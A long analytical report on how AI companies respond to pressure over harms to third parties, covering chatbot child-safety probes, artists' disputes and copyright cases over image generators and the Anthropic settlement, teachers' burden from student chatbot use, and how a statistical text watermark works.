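The press may deserve more credit than the order of events suggests, since its reporting can prompt official investigations. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. That month, according to *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (MacCarthy, 2025), a US senator announced an investigation of Meta, and the Texas attorney general began investigating both Meta and Character.AI. The senator was plainly responding to Reuters. The link is weaker for the Texas investigation, which concerned chatbots that posed as therapists. Ofcom also acted on what it called "deeply concerning reports".

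A lawsuit also brings publicity. Garcia's complaint put her son's conversations into the public record, and newspapers reported them the next day. A company that changes its product after such a suit may fear the damages, the headlines or both. It may also fear new laws. California had passed rules on chatbots a few weeks before Character.AI announced its ban, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*.

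Press reports alone seem to have produced smaller fixes. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child. Character.AI took down that chatbot and several others the Bureau had flagged, according to Nolan, but these were only a few of its many millions of characters. The ban on open-ended chat for minors came later that month, when the company was also facing several lawsuits and questions from the FTC. This fits the view that publicity can get a company to make cheap fixes, but that expensive ones take legal pressure. However, the ban also followed press coverage that included the Bureau's report, so publicity may have contributed to it.

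Internal documents would help most to separate the effects of legal pressure from those of bad publicity. Emails and meeting notes could show when OpenAI began work on parental controls, and whether Character.AI's managers were discussing damages or departing users when they decided on the ban. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public, though the most useful parts may stay sealed.

Changes in legal risk that reveal no new harm would also help separate the effect of legal pressure from that of publicity. For example, the Florida ruling of May 2025 made Character.AI more likely to have to pay, but revealed little about its chatbots that the public hadn't known since the previous October. If legal pressure were the main cause, one might expect a large change soon after the ruling. The ban came five months later, after more lawsuits, more press coverage and the FTC's questions, so this test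 gives the legal explanation only weak support. Confidential demands from regulators would make a cleaner test, because a company that changes its product after a letter nobody else has seen can't be responding to headlines about that letter.

Comparing countries with different laws could also help, because news about Grok reached places where Ofcom has no power. If X had tightened Grok only where a regulator could fine or block it, the law would be a more likely cause than bad publicity. A worldwide change would be harder to interpret, because applying one rule everywhere is often cheaper. Subscription and advertising records from the weeks between the first reports and the first official action would show whether customers had begun to leave before then.

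## Artists and generative AI, 2022 to 2026

An illustrator who loses commissions rarely knows which image generator to blame, whereas Megan Garcia knew which company's chatbot her son had been talking to. Artists have complained loudly since image generators became widely available in 2022, so AI companies have long known about their objections. Some companies gave in within days. Others offered opt-out forms that took hours to fill in, and OpenAI promised a better tool but did not deliver it on time.

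### Three complaints that need different remedies

Many artists object to companies training on their work without consent or pay. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, after training it on more than two billion captioned pictures from the web. The German non-profit LAION had published the list of links to these pictures, so artists could search it for their own work. OpenAI and Midjourney, which makes a competing generator, published no such list.

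Even artists who find their pictures on a list of training images can't show what those pictures contributed, because training adjusts the model slightly for each of billions of examples. If a developer agreed to pay $1 billion for two billion pictures, or 50 cents each, an illustrator with 400 pictures in the collection would get $200, which is far too little to sue over alone.

Without a list of the works used in training, a claim can fail before anyone discusses how much is owed. In November 2026, Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the European Union's highest court, considered a Hungarian website operator's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* treated the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the operator's articles.

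Imitation of an artist's style can be easy to notice. By September 2022, users of image generators had included the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, in about 93,000 prompts, by one count reported in MIT Technology Review. He worried that people searching for his paintings would find the imitations instead. But a picture posted online rarely shows which generator made it, and the company that built the generator may no longer control the software. After Stability AI released a version of its generator that responded poorly to Rutkowski's name, users complained and somebody made an add-on that restored the style.

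Copyright generally protects particular works and not styles, so a company can admit that its images resemble an artist's work and still deny doing anything wrong. Stability AI and two other companies argued in October 2026 that pictures resembling a firm's car photographs copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). A freelance artist faced a similar problem when he accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to base book covers on his art. A judge dismissed his claims in July because the artist hadn't shown substantial similarity, though the dismissal may not be final, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

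Lost commissions are the hardest harm to trace. The client may have used a generator, cut the budget, or hired another illustrator who works faster with AI. Even if the artist finds out which generator the client used, withdrawing it might not have saved the commission, because several others could have done the job.

Fixing one of artists' complaints about image generators can leave others unaddressed. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator mainly on pictures from its own stock library, plus openly licensed and out-of-copyright material. This partly addresses the objection to training on artists' work without their consent, but illustrators can still lose commissions to Firefly. A generator that refuses to imitate named artists may still have been trained on their pictures. Whether losing work to a cheaper competitor calls for regulation is a separate question, but it helps to know how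 much work artists have lost.

### How much work has gone

Freelance platforms offer the best evidence of how generative AI affects demand for artists' work, because clients advertise jobs there and researchers can compare the work that AI does well with the work it doesn't. Suppose advertisements for illustrations fall from 1,000 a month to 900 after a generator comes out, while advertisements for comparison jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,050. If illustration would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the comparison jobs, the generator reduced demand by about 14%.

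In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied nearly 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. They found that posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators became available. After ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to posts for jobs that needed more manual skills.

Fewer job posts don't translate directly into lower incomes. An earlier study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed individual freelancers on another large platform. After the image generators came out, freelancers in design, image editing and art got about 4% fewer jobs a month and earned about 9% less. Good past performance didn't protect them, and there were signs that the most successful freelancers suffered more. These percentages are smaller than the drop in job posts, which may be because the platform was different or because freelancers found other kinds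 of work as advertisements for their usual jobs disappeared.

Translators appear to have lost more. In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues sorted job posts into 116 kinds of skill. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% relative to the earlier trend, and jobs lasting one to three weeks declined most. Demand for other skills grew, so a weak freelance market overall doesn't explain the fall.

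Machine translation was already reducing translators' opportunities before ChatGPT. Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared 695 American local labour markets between 2010 and 2023, using Google searches to measure how quickly people in each place took up Google Translate. They estimated in 2025 that without machine translation, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs. An individual translator could not have seen that loss, since many of the jobs were never created.

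Goldberg and Lam, in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), studied a large online image marketplace after it began to accept AI-generated pictures. The number of pictures on sale rose sharply and buyers benefited from the wider choice, but some artists who worked without AI left. The marketplace could therefore do well while its original artists did badly, so artists put little pressure on it by leaving.

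Other studies found little loss or even a benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. In 2025 they reported that AI chatbots had essentially no effect on either, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The 11 occupations they studied included journalists and marketing staff, but not illustrators, translators or musicians. Employees also have contracts, so an employer who needs less art or writing may take years to cut their pay, whereas a client can stop commissioning a freelancer.

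Some artists gain from using the generators themselves. In a 2024 paper, Zhou and Lee examined more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Users who adopted image generators produced 25% more work, and each view of their work became 50% more likely to result in a "favourite". More favourites don't necessarily mean more income, though, and if every illustrator can produce a quarter more while clients want the same number of pictures, prices will probably fall.

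Surveys reach people the platform studies miss, such as book illustrators who find work through an agent. In a 2025 survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators, about a third of respondents said they had lost work to AI. In a similar survey by the Society of Authors a year earlier, which received about 800 replies, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and larger shares said it had reduced their income.

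These percentages are probably too high for the professions as a whole, because someone who has lost work has more reason to answer. Respondents may also blame AI for commissions that disappeared for other reasons. But the surveys could miss people who had already given up illustration.

The best-known figures for musicians are forecasts. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, estimated in a December 2024 study that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many listeners and advertisers will accept AI music, and CISAC has a stake in the result because its members collect royalties that AI music could reduce. The study is weak evidence of what musicians have already lost.

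The evidence of losses on freelance platforms is convincing, especially for short jobs with simple instructions, but it doesn't show how the average illustrator has fared. Much of the data also ends in 2023, and the generators have improved a great deal since then. An artist couldn't use any of these studies to work out which AI company was responsible for a particular lost commission.

### When the customers are artists

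The table compares companies that sell to artists, or depend on them for website content, with two developers that serve a much wider public.

| Company | Main customers | What artists objected to | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celsys, maker of Clip Studio Paint | Illustrators and comic artists | A planned image generator, announced 29 November 2022 | Dropped the plan on 2 December |
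| DeviantArt | Artists and their fans | Having to opt out of outside AI training, November 2022 | Changed the default within about a day |
| Adobe | Designers, photographers and illustrators | Terms that seemed to allow AI training on customers' files, June 2024 | Published new terms within about two weeks |
| ArtStation | Artists and the studios that hire them | AI pictures on the site and outside training, December 2022 | Offered a "NoAI" tag that artists had to apply themselves |
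| Stability AI | People and businesses that use its models | Training on pictures from the web | Promised in December 2022 to honour opt-outs in a later model |
| OpenAI | The general public and businesses | Training on pictures from the web | Offered an opt-out form in 2023 and promised a better tool by 2025 |

When customers objected to Celsys's plan to add a generator based on Stable Diffusion to Clip Studio Paint, a drawing program popular with comic artists, the company gave them nearly everything they wanted. Each artist could stop paying for updates out of self-interest. Some feared that clients would suspect them of using AI because their drawing program included it.

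DeviantArt responded quickly but conceded little. Its new default labeled every picture "noai", a request that outside developers not train on it. Developers can ignore the label, and it can't remove a picture from a model that has already trained on it. DeviantArt also kept DreamUp, its own generator, which ran on Stable Diffusion. Artists later sued DeviantArt along with Stability AI and Midjourney.

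Adobe's customers were reacting to a pop-up that asked them to accept terms giving the company access to their files, including by "automated and manual methods". Adobe said it had never trained Firefly on customers' files, and its new terms committed it not to. But photographers and illustrators who sold pictures through Adobe's stock library couldn't opt out of having them used to train Firefly, though Adobe paid them a bonus. Adobe gave its customers more protection than its stock contributors, even though it did business with both groups and many people belonged to both.

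ArtStation doesn't fit the pattern well. DeviantArt had applied the new tag to everything by default, but ArtStation chose not to, even though its users covered the site with protest pictures in December 2022. Artists found it hard to leave because game and film studios recruited there, so an artist who left alone gave up possible jobs.

### Opt-outs and the missing Media Manager

Model developers mostly offered an opt-out, which left artists responsible for excluding their own pictures. By March 2023 artists and websites had registered more than 80 million pictures that Stability AI had agreed to leave out of Stable Diffusion 3. That was around 3% of the number used to train the original model. People had already downloaded the earlier versions, which Stability AI couldn't recall.

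In 2023, around the release of its image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI introduced a form for artists to submit the pictures they wanted left out of future training. An illustrator with 600 pictures who spent five minutes on each would need 50 hours. If ten developers each had such a form, the job would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The illustrator would still have to find copies that clients and fans had posted elsewhere. An opt-in scheme would shift the work to the developer, who would have to find each artist and ask permission.

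In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that was supposed to identify copyrighted text, pictures, audio and video and let owners say whether OpenAI could use them for training. OpenAI aimed to have it ready by 2025 but missed that date. TechCrunch reported in early January 2025 that people familiar with the company hadn't regarded the tool as a priority, and that a former employee couldn't remember anyone working on it.

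The opt-out tool may have been difficult to build. It would have had to recognise cropped and altered copies and settle competing claims to the same picture. But OpenAI was releasing major new models at the time, so the delay seems to reflect its priorities as well as the difficulty. Ordinary ChatGPT users also had no new reason to worry when OpenAI missed the deadline.

OpenAI did act on imitation, which was cheaper to fix. DALL-E 3 declined requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. The company loosened this rule in March 2025, when a new image generator in ChatGPT set off a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The generator still refused to imitate individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles", although people closely associate the Ghibli style with the studio's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive. Sam Altman,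 OpenAI's chief executive, wrote during the craze that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. The feature brought in far more business than most refusals could have saved by avoiding bad publicity.

### What else could explain the difference

The companies with artists as customers responded faster, as the profit rule predicts, but the demands they faced also cost less to meet. Celsys cancelled a feature it hadn't released. Adobe rewrote terms to rule out something it said it wasn't doing. Stability AI, by contrast, would have had to retrain its main product without millions of pictures or find and pay the people who made them.

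Having artists as customers helped less when a fix required the company to give up a lot. DeviantArt quickly relabelled pictures but kept the generator, and Adobe kept Firefly. OpenAI, whose main customers were not artists, still met a smaller demand by blocking artists' names. These cases suggest that how much a company had to give up mattered at least as much as who its customers were, though six companies are too few to separate the two reliably.

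The choice of cases also exaggerates the contrast. Journalists write more often about a company that reverses itself in a day than about one that ignores its customers until they give up. A fairer test would cover every creative-software company that added generative AI after 2022, and count how many faced objections from customers and how many of those backed down. Some probably kept features their customers disliked, and the complaints have since been forgotten.

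Whether artists already talked to one another and agreed on a demand may also matter. Clip Studio Paint users already discussed the program together and could name the exact feature they wanted removed. People angry about AI training had a much broader grievance, and they disagreed about whether they wanted payment, a right to refuse, or no image generators at all. Stability AI could not have satisfied them all with one change, even if it had wanted to.

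### Characters in Sora

OpenAI launched the second version of Sora, its video generator, with a video-sharing app on 30 September 2025. The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was telling film studios and talent agencies that they would have to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear in Sora's videos. After the launch, users quickly filled the app with well-known cartoon and game characters.

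On 3 October, three days after the Sora app launched, Altman wrote that OpenAI would give rights holders more detailed control, similar to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to real people's faces. Illustrators had been complaining for three years and still had no opt-in for the use of their work in training.

A film studio has advantages that most illustrators lack. Famous cartoon characters are easy to recognise, and when a video is made in Sora and posted on Sora's app, it is clear which company's tool made it. Copyright can protect a character even when it doesn't protect the style of drawing. A handful of studios own many of the best-known characters, so each has enough at stake to act alone, as Olson's theory of small groups predicts. OpenAI also hoped to do business with the studios.

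The Motion Picture Association, which represents the largest American studios, demanded "immediate and decisive action" on 6 October, after Altman's post, so its statement can't have caused the reversal. The talent agency CAA also objected that week. But the studios had known about the opt-out plan before the launch, and the press reported that Disney had already refused permission. Private objections and fear of lawsuits probably mattered more than the publicity.

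OpenAI's new policy covered characters that appeared in the videos. It didn't require the company to ask before training on films, and it didn't help an illustrator whose complaint was about style or lost commissions. Blocking a list of characters costs much less than training a new model without them.

Even wealthy opponents don't always win quickly. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. In August 2026 the studios were still opposing Midjourney's attempt to narrow the case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney sells little besides image and video generation, and it had less to gain from good relations with Hollywood than OpenAI did.

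### What Anthropic paid for

Authors are usually as scattered as illustrators, but a class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which can combine many small claims into a large one. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for training its chatbot Claude on pirated copies of their books. A judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026, the largest known in a US copyright case, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

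The settlement resolved a claim over pirated copies of the books, and the money wasn't a fee for training. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup had ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But he also found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by storing more than seven million pirated copies in a "central library" that it wouldn't necessarily use for training.

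Anthropic's settlement covered books it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Each book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. Its copyright owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The settlement dealt only with past conduct and did not give Anthropic a licence for future training. It also left authors free to sue over what Claude writes. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but didn't have to retrain or withdraw Claude.

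These conditions cut the seven million copies down to about 482,000 books. Many of the copies were duplicates, but the rules also excluded unregistered books, including many by foreign and self-published authors. Illustrators whose pictures Anthropic or anyone else had collected from ordinary websites got nothing unless they held rights in a listed book. Some copyright owners objected that the deal wrongly excluded them, but the judge overruled them.

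Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported a payment of about $3,000 for each book. Owners had claimed about 91% of the books by then. Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,000 books gives $3,112 each, or about $2,900 after subtracting the roughly $101 million the judge awarded the lawyers, but before other costs. An author who split that equally with a publisher would receive about $1,450.

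US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work that is wilfully infringed. For 482,000 books, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion. Before the parties agreed on the final list, the potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the profit rule, F is the expected loss from legal penalties, and Anthropic's F was very large whether or not customers left over how it had obtained its books.

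The class action also solved the problem Olson described. The lawyers paid for the case in the hope of a share of the award, so no author had to find the money. Authors belonged to the class unless they opted out, so this time the default favoured them. Some opted out and sued separately, perhaps because they expected more than $3,000 or wanted a ruling about training.

For other companies, the lesson was to obtain books legally before training on them. Anthropic had later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and Alsup ruled that this was fair use too. When a company bought a book that way, the author would have earned at most an ordinary royalty on one copy, and nothing if the copy was second-hand.

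### The courts up to December 2026

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use. According to Ohio State University Libraries, the two that mattered most in the early AI decisions were the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The second could cover an artist's lost commissions if judges count competition from new works that don't closely copy the old ones.

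Two judges in the same California court disagreed within two days in June 2025 about whether competition from AI-generated works should count against fair use. Judge William Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Their future books might compete with existing ones, but he thought copyright law wasn't meant to prevent that. Judge Vince Chhabria, in a case authors had brought against Meta, rejected the comparison because a model could produce endless competing works. He believed that flooding the market this way would often defeat a fair use defence.

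Meta won anyway, because the authors hadn't given Chhabria enough evidence of harm to the market. In the law professor Contreras's (2026) summary of the decision, training was usually not fair use but Meta prevailed "due to poor lawyering". After that ruling, studies of lost work could help decide a case. But a 17% fall in advertisements on a freelance platform doesn't show that one defendant's model reduced sales of one plaintiff's work, so a court might want more specific evidence.

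The first American appeals court to decide a case about AI training ruled for the copyright owner. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 the court rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to train a competing legal search engine. Ross had closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, so it had no product left to change when the court ruled.

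That decision may help artists less than it first appears. The court called it an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted that the court also stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, though lawyers expected litigants to test its reasoning in the generative AI cases almost at once. An image generator competes with illustrators, but it also has many other uses, and its output usually doesn't replace one particular picture.

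A judge in New York was considering several lawsuits against OpenAI together. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, argued in October that companies already buy licences for AI training, so unlicensed training deprives owners of real income. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training on copyrighted material is fair use. The licensing argument is strongest for a publisher or record company with a large catalogue to sell, since a developer is unlikely to negotiate separately with an illustrator over 400 pictures.

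Music publishers are well placed to make such an argument, and they can often show word-for-word copying. Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked a California judge to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that the judge heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling. In November a California judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but let them amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

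Some artists have brought claims under a different law, which restricts removing names and other ownership details from a work. It might have suited illustrators, because it is easier to describe how a signature was removed than how a picture influenced a model. In August 2026 a judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim of this kind against Meta but let the artist correct it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. In September an appeals court rejected a broad reading of the same law. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision as a win for programmers and internet users, who might otherwise have faced a new kind of copyright claim.

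European cases have depended partly on where training took place and what the model reproduced. Getty Images, a picture agency large enough to sue alone, took Stability AI to court in London. Its evidence was unusually good because some of the generated pictures included versions of Getty's watermark. But Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain, and in November 2025 the High Court rejected most of what remained. A year later Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

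In November 2025 a Munich court reached a different result, holding OpenAI liable because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could reproduce them. A songwriter can give the chatbot a short prompt and compare its answer with the original line by line, but an illustrator whose influence shows only in the lighting or the faces has nothing so exact to compare.

In November 2026, the EU court adviser Szpunar gave an opinion that was mixed for copyright owners. He accepted that training involves copying protected works but saw no unreasonable prejudice to their owners under the EU's exception for text and data mining. That exception is itself a kind of opt-out, because it lets owners of works on the web reserve their rights. He was more critical of chatbots that retrieve a publisher's articles to answer questions. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but a ruling along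 those lines could force Google to pay fees, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

The artists' own class action is much further from a result. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023 and later added the AI company Runway. The judge will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether they can represent other artists and whether he can decide the case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). That will be four years and eight months after they sued, and the court hasn't set a trial date. If the judge decides that the artists' claims differ too much to be heard together, each illustrator will have to decide whether to sue alone.

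## Teachers and student use of chatbots, 2022 to 2026

Unlike artists, who can take an AI company to court, a teacher who spends an evening working out whether a student wrote an essay has no obvious legal claim against anyone. The many students who cause this extra work are also the chatbot companies' users, so the profit rule predicts little help for teachers. *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) reported that only three in ten schools had rules for it. But many teachers also save time by using chatbots themselves, which makes the overall effect on them harder to judge.

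### What one doubtful essay costs

Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a teacher could treat a competent essay as fair evidence that the student understood the subject. Students could cheat, but it took some effort or money. Now that a chatbot can write a passable essay in seconds, teachers have reason to doubt even the essays that students wrote themselves.

Two-thirds of the 1,057 American college teachers surveyed online for Elon University and AAC&U's *The AI Challenge* (2026) thought they were at least somewhat effective at recognising AI-written content. Nobody tested whether they were right, and the sample doesn't represent all college teachers.

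Checking whether a student used a chatbot takes teachers time. *Faculty Experience with Generative AI Integration into the Teaching and Learning Process* (2026) describes two instructors who ran essays through Turnitin's detection software and then had to interview students about the results. They imposed penalties in several cases.

Even when a student fully admits how they used a chatbot, it may be unclear whether they cheated. Elon University and AAC&U asked college teachers about a student who gets a detailed outline from a chatbot and then writes the paper from it. Of the teachers, 52% called this cheating, 29% called it legitimate and 18% weren't sure. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), only a third of American schoolteachers said their school had a formal policy on students' use of AI.

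Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys British teachers daily, found that 58% of secondary teachers had suspected a student of using AI against instructions, but only 13% had applied a sanction, according to the Mr Barton Maths Podcast. Most spoke briefly to the student and took no further action.

A false accusation harms the student far more than the teacher. Someone who wrote an essay alone at home has little evidence to prove it, and a finding of misconduct can damage a degree. A literature professor who writes the newsletter Interrupted Thoughts described a "growing cottage industry of lawyers" who advise accused students. Honest students, like teachers, are third parties, because chatbots can bring them under suspicion even though they may never have used one.

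Teachers can avoid some of these disputes by changing the work they set. One instructor in the *Faculty Experience* study replaced online discussion forums with in-class quizzes after beginning to feel that students were using AI to write both their posts and their replies. Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, used to give extra credit for beach clean-ups if students showed her a photo. She stopped after her son showed her how easily AI could fake one, according to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026).

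Some teachers ask for more evidence instead, such as a written reflection on how the student used AI. That gives the teacher another document to judge, and an article in Times Higher Education pointed out that in large courses teachers repeat this process hundreds of times.

Supervised writing settles most doubts about authorship but uses up lesson time. If a class meets for three hours a week and spends one of them on essays that students used to write at home, the teacher loses a third of the teaching time. Some teachers can't supervise writing at all. Josh Kauffman teaches English at a virtual school in Alabama, so he can only tell his students that he would rather read their own writing, typos included.

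### How many teachers report these costs

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey of American teachers for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers in Britain for the education trade show Bett, as Kenney reports in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*. D2L's *Instructor Workload* gives figures for college instructors, but D2L sells course software with AI features, so it has an interest in how instructors see AI.

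| Survey | Who answered | Question or statement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laird and colleagues | 806 US teachers of grades 6 to 12, on the 2024–25 school year | Student use of AI has created an "additional burden" in judging whether work is the student's own | 71% agreed |
| Ipsos | 545 US schoolteachers, April–May 2026 | "AI is eroding the level of trust between students and teachers" | 59% agreed, 23% disagreed |
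| Ipsos | The same teachers | AI makes it harder to assess what students know | 57% agreed, 27% disagreed |
| Kenney | UK secondary teachers, June 2026 | Whether they had suspected unauthorised AI use in the past four weeks | 57% had |
| D2L | College instructors, 2025 | Whether AI had changed their workload | 38% said it rose, 11% said it fell |

The 71% figure is probably somewhat high, because people tend to agree with survey statements. The workload question let instructors report an increase or a decrease, and more than three times as many reported an increase. Of those, 71% cited cheating as a reason, 61% cited redesigning assessments and 47% cited the time it took to learn the tools.

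Teachers have changed how they work, and those changes are better evidence of a burden than what teachers say about trust. In the Ipsos poll, 39% said they now required more handwritten assignments because of AI, and 39% said they required more in-class assignments. The poll also found that 16% set less homework and 13% had redesigned assignments to allow or require AI use.

College teachers are doing the same. Every Learner Everywhere's *Time for Class 2026 Highlights the Intersection of AI-Integrated Assessment and Student* surveyed more than 1,500 instructors and reported that 47% of faculty were changing their assessments because of AI. Some had gone back to in-class exams and handwritten "blue books". Others built AI into the work, for example by asking students to criticise a chatbot's answer, and they reported less trouble with cheating and attendance, though they may have had smaller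 classes or keener students to begin with.

Teachers' concern about cheating has grown, even though they have had time to get used to chatbots. According to D2L's *AI Is Here. The Question Now Is What You Do With It*, 55% of faculty named cheating as a top challenge in 2026, up from 36% in 2024.

### Fifteen minutes a week

None of these surveys included a question about how long the checking takes. If it takes a teacher 15 extra minutes a week, that adds up to 9.35 hours over the 37.4-week school year that Gallup uses in its estimates. If a teacher's time is worth $40 an hour, each teacher loses $374 worth of time a year.

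For a million teachers, the total is 9.35 million hours, or $374 million. If only 71% of them have the extra work, which is the share who reported a burden to Laird and colleagues, the total is still about $266 million. A company would call its lawyers immediately if a single customer had lost that much. But no teacher will hire a lawyer over a loss of $374, and Olson's explanation of why large groups stay silent applies fully here.

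The 15 minutes is an assumption, and the true figure must vary widely. A primary school teacher may spend no time on this. In the British survey, 76% of secondary teachers thought they had graded AI-generated work in the past year, but only 16% of primary teachers thought so.

### The hours teachers save

Teachers also use chatbots for some of their own work. Naber told NPR that writing multiple-choice questions used to take her more than an hour and now takes five minutes. Joann Purcell, a maths teacher near Chicago, found so many mistakes in AI-written questions that she might as well have written them herself, but she uses AI to plan training for colleagues.

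In the Ipsos poll, 62% of teachers had used AI for their work. Of those, 8% said it saved them more than five hours a week, 14% three to five hours, 34% one to two hours and 29% less than an hour, while 14% said it saved no time. If the first four groups saved 6, 4, 1.5 and 0.5 hours respectively, the average user saved about 1.7 hours a week. The average across all teachers, including those who had never used AI, was about one hour.

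Gallup got a much higher figure. Teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, or about six working weeks over the school year. Gallup left out occasional users, but that can't explain much of the gap. About 53% of the teachers in the Ipsos poll used AI for planning or administrative work at least one day a week, and even if all the savings went to them, they would average only about two hours a week. Both surveys rely on teachers' estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI, which is hard to judge.

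The British survey's figures are closer to Ipsos's. Regular users most often said they saved one or two hours a week. Half of the teachers who used AI said it had eased their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours, because other demands filled the time. Teachers may use some of the saved time for things they value. Gallup's respondents mentioned more detailed feedback, individual lessons and getting home earlier.

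An average saving of one hour a week is four times the 15 minutes assumed for checking, so chatbots may save the average schoolteacher time overall. This doesn't hold for every teacher, because the time saved and the time spent checking fall on different parts of the job. Teachers use AI mostly to prepare lessons and materials. Only 7% of the English teachers in the National Education Union's *State of education* survey used it for marking, and doubts about authorship arise mostly in marking. According to the College Board, faculty in writing-heavy subjects such as English and history reported more student AI use and took a more negative view of AI than those in science and business. An English teacher who likes writing her own lessons may have to do the extra checking without saving any time on preparation.

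The time teachers save by using chatbots is also a poor reason to ignore the harm from students passing off AI-written essays as their own. If a company made these essays easier to recognise, teachers could still use its chatbot to write quizzes and would save just as much time on planning.

Teachers could in principle stop using a chatbot in protest, but one who gives up ChatGPT loses the hour a week it saves, and the students keep using it.

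### How a company can mark its text

OpenAI built a text watermarking tool that could have reduced the checking. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer puts in AI-written text so that software can recognise it later. A chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Often several would do about equally well, and the chatbot picks one partly at random. OpenAI's watermark slightly alters those choices, according to Search Engine Journal.

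A simplified design shows how this can work, though OpenAI's may differ in its details. Before writing each word, the program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide its vocabulary into two halves, green and red. It then slightly favours green words, so if "large" is green and "big" is red, it writes "large" a little more often than it otherwise would. The division changes from word to word, so no word is always green and readers don't notice the preference.

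Anyone who has the key can work out which words were green and count them. Someone who writes without the key will use green words about half the time. For a text of *n* words with *G* green ones, the detector calculates

z = (G − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

which measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. In a 400-word essay, chance gives about 200 green words. If the watermark raises the share to 65%, the essay has 260 and z is 6. An unmarked essay would score that high about once in a billion times. Short texts are harder to judge. A 50-word answer with 33 green words has about the same share, but roughly one unmarked answer in 60 would reach that count by luck.

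The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that internal OpenAI documents described the tool as 99.9% effective. BGR took this to mean that the tool can detect 99.9% of ChatGPT's text. A teacher would also need to know how often it flags human writing, which the 99.9% figure doesn't show. In the simplified design, a developer can make these false flags as rare as it likes by requiring a higher score, but the detector then misses more of the watermarked essays.

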